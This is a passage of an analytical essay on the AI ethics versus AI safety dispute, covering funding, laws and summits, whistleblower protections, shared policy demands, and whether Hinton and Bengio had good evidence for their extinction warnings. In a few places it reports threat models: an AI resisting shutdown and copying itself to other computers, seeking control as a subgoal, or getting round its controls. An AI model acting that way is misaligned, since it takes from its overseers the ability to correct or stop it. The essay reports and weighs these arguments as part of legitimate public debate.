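Grunewald also has the best data on funding, which come from two foundations that were already supporting the critics. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, or about four times as much per year. Its grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two, about two-thirds more per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but they did not say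 over what period.

This is evidence only against a sudden loss of money. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the August awards may reflect decisions that staff made before Hinton's first interview. Organisations that attract famous critics are also likely to do better at raising money than a legal clinic that helps people appeal benefit decisions. And the figures leave out universities, governments and the companies' own ethics teams, which probably had most of the money for studying bias.

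Häggström relies on Grunewald for his conclusions about funding, as do Swoboda and colleagues, so the three should count as one piece of evidence. These writers mostly lean towards AI safety, which doesn't make the finding wrong, but it would be more convincing if someone from AI ethics had checked it. Grunewald's data cannot show whether work on present harms lost funding between 2024 and 2026.

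### Laws, summits and government institutes

The first big American test suggested that talk of extinction had not drawn attention away from present harms. In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little effort, however, and Congress passed none of them that year.

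California's decisions on AI bills in 2024 are stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. One of his stated objections was that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might do as much damage.

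International meetings are a better example for the critics. At the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to play down present harms, and thought existing international processes and national laws were the best way to deal with them.

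This argument has some merit. A machine that escapes human control in one country threatens every other, while a country can ban a biased hiring program on its own. Swoboda and colleagues compare the summit to climate talks, which don't spend much time on habitat loss. But leaving discrimination to national governments works only if they act on it, and in 2025 two of the most important ones pulled back.

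President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, removing both the federal commitments on bias and the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. His government wanted fewer rules of either kind, so concern about extinction gained nothing from the loss of the commitments on bias. Häggström had described this possibility the year before, when he wrote that he thought AI ethics and AI safety were natural allies against people who want companies to race ahead without restrictions.

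In February 2025 the British government changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which it had launched around the time of the summit, to the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would prioritize risks from the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

This is the closest thing to a documented case of what Buolamwini described. A public body created largely because of fears about the most powerful AI systems dropped one of the critics' main subjects and kept several of the other side's. It also fits the warning in *What Is AI Safety?* that a narrow definition of the field determines which experts governments consult.

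But the institute still works on present harms, including fraud and sexual images of children. The change of name suggests that national security was the stronger influence, and the government might have dropped bias anyway to please an American administration hostile to the subject. The critics can fairly say that extinction talk helped create an institution in which bias was easy to drop, but not that the government would have spent the money on bias without the institute.

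The claim that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms is weak for legislation and stronger for summits and safety institutes. Even there, the effect may be on who gets invited and which projects an agency chooses, which is harder to count than bills. If attention did shift, AI safety researchers were probably not asking for it. Häggström expected to find each community telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

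### September 2026

Nearly all of this evidence dates from when few people outside the field followed the argument about extinction. That changed on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and was leaving Anthropic, accused the companies in a post on X of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views of the post the next day, and Forlini (2026) over 150 million the day after that. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

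For comparison, when Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post had 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Bengio had also warned of extinction in May 2026, as The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* noted, but with far less effect.

Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to public anger over data centres. When Hinton quit Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue, and his warning had no such anger to build on. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction. On this account, anger about a present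 harm made people readier to listen to a warning about extinction, whereas the distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and by repeating it they make it seem more plausible to others. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. This explanation also suggests how distraction could happen quickly, because a cascade concentrates everyone's attention on the same claim regardless of the evidence for it.

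Legislators noticed this time, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. This makes Gebru's 2023 complaint about lawmakers more plausible than when she made it, since a Senate committee that spends the autumn on a pause has less time for data protection. She renewed the charge on 1 October in an interview with Amy Goodman, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). She described the companies' response as "a ploy for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules that would bind them, when existing laws could already hold them liable.

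Views of a post don't measure what people stopped reading or debating, and a month is too short to see whether legislation on discrimination, privacy or labour has stalled. Electricity bills may be the present harm that gains most from the surge, because voters already cared about them. People denied housing by a scoring system don't have comparable support among voters, and a crowded legislative calendar would affect them most.

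## Did the two groups want different rules for AI?

The two groups disagreed less about rules for AI than about its dangers. Both wanted governments to make AI companies disclose more, accept outside testing and answer for the harm they cause. They differed over which systems to regulate, who should regulate them, and whether a government should be able to stop a company from building a model that has not yet caused harm.

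### The two lists of demands

In March 2023 the four *Stochastic Parrots* authors asked for "regulation that enforces transparency", according to TechCrunch's *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*. For Bender, transparency included openness about training data. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI at the time called withholding this information "a matter of safety".

Gebru thought existing law could handle much of the regulation of AI. On Reimagining the Internet, she complained that OpenAI said its model understood language without specifying which languages, although it did not work at all in Tigrinya, her mother's language. She thought such claims would ordinarily count as deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already polices.

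The AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded, wanted regulators to examine a model's data and design during development. Its director, Amba Kak, told Congress that competition rules could help against cloud companies that exploit their dominance, copyright against image generators that use artists' work, and data regulation against firms that carelessly collect personal information (Kak, 2023).

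Bengio supplied most of the detail on the other side. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, he listed four things governments can influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its behaviour matches what people intend, how capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. He wanted a ban on powerful systems that are not convincingly safe, and research spending on the scale of the space programme. He also proposed secure laboratories, overseen by several countries, to develop defences against rogue AI.

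Bengio wanted regulation to cover "all current and anticipated risks and harms", with more scrutiny for more severe ones. That October he and Hinton published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with about two dozen experts. In the paper and a policy supplement, they urged people to "address ongoing harms and anticipate emerging risks", according to Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now*.

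| Subject | The critics | Hinton and Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Companies document training data and foreseeable harms | Protocols and oversight for people who work on powerful AI |
| Enforcement | Mostly existing agencies and laws | New national and international frameworks |
| Research money | Effects of training data, privacy, energy use | Safety and governance, defences against rogue AI |
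| Data workers | End exploitative practices | Not a main demand |
| Stopping AI | Refuse to build tools people don't want | Ban powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |

### Could the same rules deal with both dangers?

In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to the same Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) made the strongest claim that the two groups could support the same rules. She acknowledged the divide over whether current harms or existential risk should come first, but believed the solutions were "largely the same".

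She reasoned that models learn to produce things like those in their training data. A model trained on pictures of children can probably generate them, and one trained on hacking instructions can probably help with hacking. She wanted developers to test, under controlled conditions, which kinds of data lead to which behaviour, and to repeat the tests as they make a model larger. They could then predict discrimination, but also a system that activates weapons and generates false denials that it did so. Companies could show sensitive data to independent experts under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing it.

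Records of training data would work well for dangers that come from imitation. A record showing that a model had learned from bomb-making instructions would help anyone worried about terrorism, and one showing that it had learned from racist forums would help a civil rights group.

But Bengio told the subcommittee in 2023 that people could lose control of AI in another way. A system might conclude that it must not be turned off, because then it could not achieve the goal somebody gave it. This could happen even if its training data contained nothing similar. Mitchell noted that researchers disagree about whether models can do things that have no counterpart in their data. If models can, documenting the data is not enough, and regulators also need to test what the finished model does.

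Arnold and Toner (2024) made a more modest case in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*. Both worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and Helen Toner is a former OpenAI board member. They identified policies that each side could support for its own reasons: more AI expertise in government, better ways to measure AI's risks, independent auditors, a public record of AI incidents, disclosure rules and clear liability. The incident record, for example, could include both a wrongly refused benefit claim and an AI agent that got round its controls.

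The two groups also had some of the same opponents. In September 2022, ten industry associations opposed making developers of general-purpose AI legally liable under the EU's AI Act, according to the AI Now Institute. Kak and Alex Hanna of DAIR argued that the Act should cover general-purpose AI, in comments that the Mozilla Foundation published.

Arnold and Toner thought the feud was "helping clear the field for tech lobbyists", and pointed out that dozens of AI bills had largely failed to progress in Congress. The feud's effect is plausible but hard to show, because Congress fails to pass many bills whose supporters get along, and the industry would still have lobbied if the two groups had been united.

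### Where the rules conflict

Gebru wanted bodies like the FTC to enforce the law, and saw talk of a new agency for existential risk as a distraction. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a new federal agency was called for at the hearing where Bengio testified. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which would itself be regulated, told the senators there that regulation would be "a rubber stamp" unless somebody could measure the risk.

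Existing agencies can act sooner than a new one, but their powers don't cover every danger. The FTC can pursue a company that misleads customers about its chatbot, but a law against deception would do little about a model that escaped from the laboratory during training, before it had any customers. Arnold and Toner also warned that the agencies carrying out Biden's AI order were typically underfunded and short of staff who understood AI. Giving these agencies the staff and powers they lack would meet part of Bengio's demand without creating a new agency.

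The groups also disagree about scope. Bengio's approach gives the most scrutiny to the most dangerous systems, which will usually be the most capable ones. Mitchell's starts with the people affected, including artists whose work ends up in training data, crowdworkers who label it, and people under surveillance. The scoring system that rated Mellow ineligible for housing in Los Angeles could be very simple, so a law about the most powerful models would not have helped her. Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. A legislature can pass both kinds of law unless it has time for only one AI bill.

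The two groups disagreed less about openness than it seems. Bengio wanted controls on who can use and modify powerful AI, which conflicts with letting anybody download a model, and Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, hosts downloadable models. But the critics mostly asked for openness about data, and a company can let an auditor inspect its data without releasing the model. The AI Now Institute was itself sceptical of "open source" AI, because only a few rich companies can afford to build the largest models, and it accepted that making them widely available could cause harm.

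Both groups could also support stopping some AI, for different reasons. Gebru said that some tools "just should not exist" and that people can refuse to build them, while others, such as speech transcription, could be helpful. Bengio's rule would require the developer of a powerful system to show that it is safe. A safe product that nobody affected by it wants would therefore satisfy Bengio but not Gebru. Gebru would accept a useful translation system that might evade human control, at least if she thought the risk imaginary, but Bengio would not.

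### Real disagreements and matters of vocabulary

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, tried to separate the two communities' real disagreements from caricatures of them. They thought both sides supported many of the same policy proposals.

They traced much of the dispute to disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. People in AI safety generally think continued progress will eventually make uncontrollable systems possible, while people in AI ethics think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects how urgent each side thinks the problem is, where it would spend money and which rules it thinks are proportionate. It also affects trust, because people who think a danger is absurd will look for hidden motives in those who warn about it.

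The two groups also disagree about values. Bristow and colleagues associate AI safety with protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and AI ethics with giving priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. This difference would remain even if everyone agreed on how likely an AI takeover is, and it explains the conflict over scope better than the conflict over new agencies.

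Some of the disagreement is about words. Using "safety" only for extinction risks suggests that a wrongful arrest is not a safety problem. "Near term" can sound like an accusation of short-sightedness, and "long term" can sound like self-praise. "Long term" is also inaccurate, since Bengio was talking about dangers that might be a few years away. Better terms would resolve these complaints, but they wouldn't change anyone's view of what the law should require.

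Social ties matter too. The two communities come from different academic disciplines and have often had little contact. Critics see AI safety as a closed circle of affluent, highly educated white men, while people in AI safety resent hearing their concerns described as a fetish or a religion. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and the names of people who gave them feedback because the subject was sensitive. This is slight evidence that personal hostility keeps people from cooperating even where they agree.

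Critics also think AI safety has attracted a disproportionate share of funding and influence, which some people in AI safety dispute. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) attributes the conflict between the two communities partly, but not solely, to financial interests and competition. That seems right, because the two groups could have equal budgets and still disagree about whether AI can escape control.

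*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* says that AI safety treats AI as a problem of control, while AI ethics treats it as a problem of justice. It also looks for technical common ground, for example between the transparency that AI ethics researchers want and the interpretability methods that AI safety researchers use to find out what happens inside a model. These overlap only partly, because a company can publish everything it knows about its data without understanding how its model works, or keep a good understanding of the model to itself.

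### Protection for employees who raise concerns

In 2023 Whittaker complained that women who raised the alarm at Google had suffered for it while senior men kept quiet. A year later Hinton and Bengio publicly supported protection for AI employees who speak out, though those employees had somewhat different concerns.

The campaign grew out of a dispute at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

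On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, two had worked at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories explained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of AI's risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

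- No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no taking away of vested financial benefits as a punishment for it.
- An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
- Freedom for staff to raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

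The risks listed in the letter ranged from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to human extinction, so they included the kind of harm Gebru had written about. The letter's legal argument also fits her case, since training a model on biased text was not a crime she could have reported.

The principles would have helped her in part. Google ordered her to withdraw a paper about the risks of language models, which it would have struggled to do if it had promised to let staff discuss those risks in public. The principles would have done less to save her job. Google said that she had resigned and that it objected to the paper because it left out relevant research, so it would have denied punishing her for criticism. Google could also have declined to adopt the principles, which were voluntary.

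Mitchell testified in September 2024 alongside Toner and William Saunders, one of the letter's signatories (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). She raised the difficulty of proving retaliation. Many American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. Mitchell wrote that a company can therefore easily retaliate and legally claim that it did not, which, as far as she could understand, made existing protections "virtually meaningless". She wanted a government-supported body where technology workers could take their concerns, as financial whistleblowers can go to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

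In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Google's dismissal of Mitchell raised the same problem, because the company gave a reason unrelated to her research.

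California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, includes protections for whistleblowers. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had sought. By August 2026 Congress was considering its own proposals, and Sayidali and colleagues wanted them expanded.

This is the clearest case of the two agendas coming together, and it partly answers Whittaker's criticism. Hinton used his name to protect people who speak out, but he did so after leaving Google and for a group that included people who shared his fears. The letter also covered only current and former employees, which left out the contractors in Kenya who read graphic text to make ChatGPT less toxic. The critics wanted better pay and conditions for those contractors, as well as the right to complain.

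### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The signatories warned of a loss of freedom and dignity as well as "potential human extinction", according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Bengio said that the public needed "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future". Gebru and others had asked for something similar in their open letter of May 2023.

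The supporters were a varied group. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported that more than 2,000 people had signed, including Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The 2023 critics were not among the prominent names in the coverage.

Gebru had a reason to like the proposal. In her Reimagining the Internet interview, she blamed the pursuit of artificial general intelligence for the race to build ever larger models, and thought companies would otherwise have used language models as components of more specific tools. A ban on superintelligence would target that pursuit. But signing would also have meant treating superintelligence as something companies might actually build, which she and Bender regarded as hype. So the two sides could both want the companies to stop but be unable to endorse the same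 reason for stopping.

### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labour unions and consumer advocates objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Groups close to each side of the 2023 quarrel therefore disliked the same draft for different reasons.

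In July the House sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for the leading developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described two proposals that Democrats put forward on a single day, a House draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers and a Senate framework for "catastrophic" risks.

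The two Democratic proposals differ much as the two sides did in 2023. Making lawsuits easier would help people AI has already harmed, while the Senate framework deals with the kind of danger Hinton and Bengio put first. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to combining the two agendas, because both sides had asked for outside scrutiny of AI companies. But audits and transparency reports fall short of the ban on unsafe systems that Bengio wanted in 2023.

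It is unclear whether Gebru, Bender, Mitchell or Whittaker supported any of these bills. Mitchell's 2024 requests for audits and due diligence fit most easily with the FRONTIER Act. Gebru had argued on Reimagining the Internet that bodies like the FTC already know how to regulate companies, so she would probably see less need for special rules for the leading developers. The act focuses on those developers, so it would do little for someone in Mellow's position.

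## Did the pioneers have good evidence for changing their minds?

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023 about how likely AI is to escape human control. They had good evidence that AI was advancing faster than they had expected, and later results support this. But their case that more capable AI would escape control had much less evidence behind it and was mostly reasoning. Some of the relevant observations came only later.

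### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton explained why he had changed his mind in a PBS interview broadcast on 9 May 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI*. For about 50 years he had assumed that computer models would get better as people made them more like the brain. He now suspected that they already learned better than the brain does.

One reason Hinton changed his mind was that PaLM, a large language model built by Google, could explain why jokes were funny. He had been using jokes to test whether such systems understood anything, and he was "slightly shocked" when PaLM passed. The test was informal. He didn't describe how he chose the jokes or how often PaLM got them wrong, and the internet contains many jokes with explanations. Still, seeing PaLM succeed where he had expected it to fail gave him some reason to reconsider.

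Hinton also compared the number of connections in artificial networks and the brain. A network's knowledge is in the strengths of its connections, which set how much each unit affects the next. He estimated that systems like ChatGPT had about a trillion connections and the brain 100 trillion, yet he thought the systems had thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any person. He inferred that they had a better way of getting information into their connections. But they also process far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as many words, so the systems may know more without learning better.

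His third reason was the most technical, and the one he found most convincing. Many copies of a digital network can pool what they learn, as follows:

1. Engineers load the same network, with identical connection strengths, onto thousands of machines.
2. Each copy processes different text. A procedure called backpropagation works out how to adjust every connection so that the copy's predictions would have been slightly better.
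3. The machines exchange these adjustments and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average. The copies are identical again, and each has gained from text that only the others processed.

Suppose one connection has a strength of 0.50 in each of two copies. One copy processes medical text and calculates that the strength should rise by 0.04. The other processes legal text and calculates that it should fall by 0.02. The average is a rise of 0.01, so both copies move to 0.51. The machines do the same for every other connection and then start on the next batch of text.

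Brains can't do this because no two have the same wiring. An adjustment that helps one brain would be useless in another, so someone who learns some quantum mechanics has to explain it in sentences, and the listener's brain has to work out its own adjustments. Hinton told PBS that people exchange hundreds of bits a second this way, while copies of a model exchange trillions. In his FAQ, Bengio estimated only a few bits a second for people.

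Hinton explained the trade-off in a lecture on 25 May, which he summarised for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing so that different machines can carry out exactly the same computation. Hardware that works more like a brain could use very little power and exploit the quirks of its own components, but its knowledge would work only on that piece of hardware and would be lost when that hardware failed. A newer machine could learn from an older one only by imitating its answers, which Hinton called "a slow and painful process". Bengio's May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* puts the power use of a human brain at about 12 watts and that of a 10,000-chip cluster for training a leading language model at about a million watts.

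Engineers were already training large networks in this way, as Bengio's essay notes, so Hinton must already have known about the technique. He said it had come to matter more to him only a couple of months earlier. That change is reasonable, since a fast way of pooling knowledge is not very alarming while the systems that use it perform poorly.

The argument is strong evidence that AI can acquire knowledge faster than people can, but it doesn't show that AI would try to take control. Hinton had a separate argument for that, which Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He expected somebody would sooner or later let AI systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards the goals people give them. He thought such a system would soon find that gaining more control is "a very good subgoal", because it helps with almost everything else.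 He offered no experiment in support of this.

He also overstated how far AI had come. According to Fortune (2023), he thought AI systems were "very close" to being more intelligent than people. But the systems of May 2023 were nowhere near able to take over from people, which was the standard he used in his later warnings.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

Bengio's new evidence was AI's ability to converse like a person. When he explained why he had signed the pause letter, he wrote that the most powerful systems could now pass the Turing test. He called this "a critical threshold". The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

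He worked out what might follow in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. The argument has four main steps:

- The brain is a biological machine, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence.
- A computer that learned as well as a person would go on to surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool its copies' experience and read the whole internet.
- People already know how to train AI to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals autonomously.
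- If those goals did not strictly include human well-being, the system could do catastrophic harm.

Bengio concluded that somebody could build such a system once the method was known, but was careful not to claim that anybody would. Like his later FAQ, the essay covers both deliberate and accidental disasters. In one accidental example, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer network might come to treat the people on the other side as obstacles.

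None of the four steps involves ChatGPT. Bengio could have written them in 2018, when he told Ford that such scenarios were science fiction. ChatGPT changed his view of how soon the third step might be possible. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recalls that he had read books about AI safety but did not take the arguments seriously until he thought about his children's future. *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026) quotes him wondering whether his one-year-old grandson would "have a life" in 20 years' time. This explains why he went back to the arguments, but it doesn't make them stronger or weaker.

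In his Senate testimony, Bengio said that all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, including LeCun, had brought forward their estimates of when AI would match people. Yet Heaven reports in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* that in June 2023 LeCun called the predictions of doom "preposterously ridiculous". So three experts with similar knowledge saw the same systems and agreed that human-level AI was coming sooner, but LeCun did not think it was much more dangerous. This suggests that the evidence of 2023 was mainly about when human-level AI would arrive.

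Bengio also conceded in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that highly dangerous AI did not yet exist and that language models had "little or no agency". He agreed in his FAQ that AI was "missing fundamental pieces", chiefly the ability to reason step by step. But he thought researchers might find these pieces within a few years, because billions of dollars were going into the attempt and language models had improved quickly just from getting bigger.

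### Does a language model have access to meaning?

Emily Bender's best-known objection, which she set out in a 2020 paper with fellow computational linguist Alexander Koller, is that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define form as the marks and sounds of a language, and meaning as the link between those forms and what people intend to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that link.

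They illustrate this with an octopus. Two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk. But when the other person is being chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick and knows only the patterns in which the words appear.

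Hinton accepted that chatbots are in a sense autocomplete, but told PBS that "a really good autocomplete" has to understand what somebody is saying. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd that shows their disagreement, a sentence in which the police denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the protesters instead of the police, and a French translator has to choose a different pronoun. Hinton would say that a system that reliably chooses correctly has understood something about police and protesters. Bender thinks that patterns in text can approximate the right choice, but that choosing correctly in general requires knowledge of meaning and of society.

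Hinton's idea of understanding also differs from Bender's. He asked PBS viewers to imagine that all cats had to be one sex and all dogs the other. Most people find it more natural to make the cats female, although nothing in logic or biology supports this. He thinks this is because the brain's pattern of activity for "cat" is more like its pattern for "woman" than for "man", and that language models learn similar patterns. In the summary of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, he wrote that language models are "by far the best model we have" of how people understand language. He told WNYC Studios, in *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, that a machine could in principle think without any sensory experience, though sensory input makes an intelligent system much easier to build.

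Hinton's example explains well why people and models make similar associations, but it answers Bender less well, since a system could learn the link between cats and women from text without any idea of what a cat is. However, her premise that models learn only from text has become less accurate. Many now learn from images too, and Hinton (2023) was already discussing such models in *Two Paths to Intelligence*, a keynote to a conference of computational linguists. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers and on whether the code they write runs, and the octopus had no feedback of this kind.

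Whether AI systems understand what they do matters less to the danger than either side sometimes implies. Chess programs beat grandmasters, though few people think the programs understand chess as grandmasters do. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio accepted that AI has no "true" intelligence if that means human-like intelligence. He called the point a distraction, arguing that the risk of catastrophe depends on what a system can do and what its goals are. He said the same about consciousness, which he thought nobody understood well and which AI might not need in order to be dangerous.

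Bender's argument therefore counts against fearing AI only if a system without access to meaning could not do difficult things. The octopus story implies that it could not, since the octopus fails as soon as it faces an unfamiliar problem, and that claim can be tested.

### Did they imagine a mind in the machine?

Whittaker thought people were seeing something that wasn't there. She told Fast Company that people "fall into a kind of trance" when a system seems to listen and respond, and compared the effect to children telling ghost stories until everybody is terrified. Bender explains in more detail why this happens. She writes that readers interpret words by considering what they know about the author and asking what that person must have been trying to convey. This requires them to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do so by reflex even when there isn't one.

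The classic case is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as turning a statement into a question or responding to the word "everybody" by asking who in particular the user had in mind. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, who can keep a conversation going while knowing very little about the world. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and some psychologists wanted to use it to treat patients.

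ELIZA is a good reason to distrust conversation as evidence of intelligence, and it weakens Bengio's appeal to the Turing test. Expertise may not protect anyone from being misled, since the psychologists were professionals too. But Bengio also used the test to raise the fear that people would manipulate voters with machines that pass for human, and a machine can fool voters whether or not it has a mind. Whittaker's point that people project minds onto text supports this concern, because that is how the manipulation would work.

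It also does not affect Hinton's argument about copies, which is about hardware and does not depend on anyone's conversations with a language model. Hinton did use psychological words. He told PBS that if a chatbot kept telling him about Beyoncé, and said when asked that it had taken him for a teenage girl, then it "really does think that". But he declined to discuss whether AI is sentient, because he thought the question "clouds the issue". So when Whittaker said that large models show no "spark of consciousness", she was rejecting a claim that neither Hinton nor Bengio relied on.

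The criticism fits other writers on existential risk better. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, identified through a September 2024 search of two databases of academic journals. They found many bold claims with little support. Many papers also described dangerous AI in terms of consciousness or self-awareness, and one described machines becoming aware of their own mortality. The reviewers concluded that people can only judge how plausible such futures are, not prove or disprove them. Their sample leaves out blogs, where Bengio published his essays, so it doesn't show whether his own claims were well supported.

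Whittaker made the strongest claim, telling Heaven in June 2023 that there was "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" that AI would pose existential risks. She was right that nobody had seen an AI system try to take over anything important, and that the basic argument is old. But the argument depends partly on what AI can do, and evidence of that had grown greatly. In 1950 no computer could hold a conversation. Bender herself writes that one that could would have seemed like very good evidence of thinking at the time. She believes ELIZA showed otherwise, but ELIZA could not write a working computer program or pass an exam.

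Whittaker also said that people could still unplug the servers, and that climate change might flood the data centres first. Her point about AI's dependence on people is sound. Hinton agreed that AI would need people for some time, and imagined it keeping them around "to keep the power stations running". Bengio had told the Senate that a system with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off, and he thought it might copy itself to other computers. Whether people could shut it down would then depend on whether they noticed in time and how much they had come to rely on it.

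### Leaked test questions and "emergent" abilities

Gebru objected to the quality of the science. One of the most basic rules of machine learning is to test a system on examples it did not see in training. On Reimagining the Internet, she complained that researchers could no longer follow this rule, because companies kept their training data secret and the data might include most of the internet. A model that passes a law school entrance exam may have seen the questions and answers in training. She cited a manuscript claiming that ChatGPT could pass exams at MIT. The professors concerned put out a statement only after other researchers had debunked the claim.

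The leakage objection was strong against many of the headlines of 2023, and it still applies to any test with public questions. Inflated scores also encourage misplaced trust, and Gebru had read about a doctor who assumed that ChatGPT's diagnoses must be accurate. But Hinton and Bengio did not rely much on exam results. Leakage could account for PaLM's ability to explain jokes, if Hinton used well-known ones, but not for the advantage that digital copies have over brains.

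She also doubted claims of emergence, meaning abilities that seem to appear suddenly when a model reaches a certain size. She complained that researchers were seeing emergence in plots with very few data points. She pointed to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 manuscript in which Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

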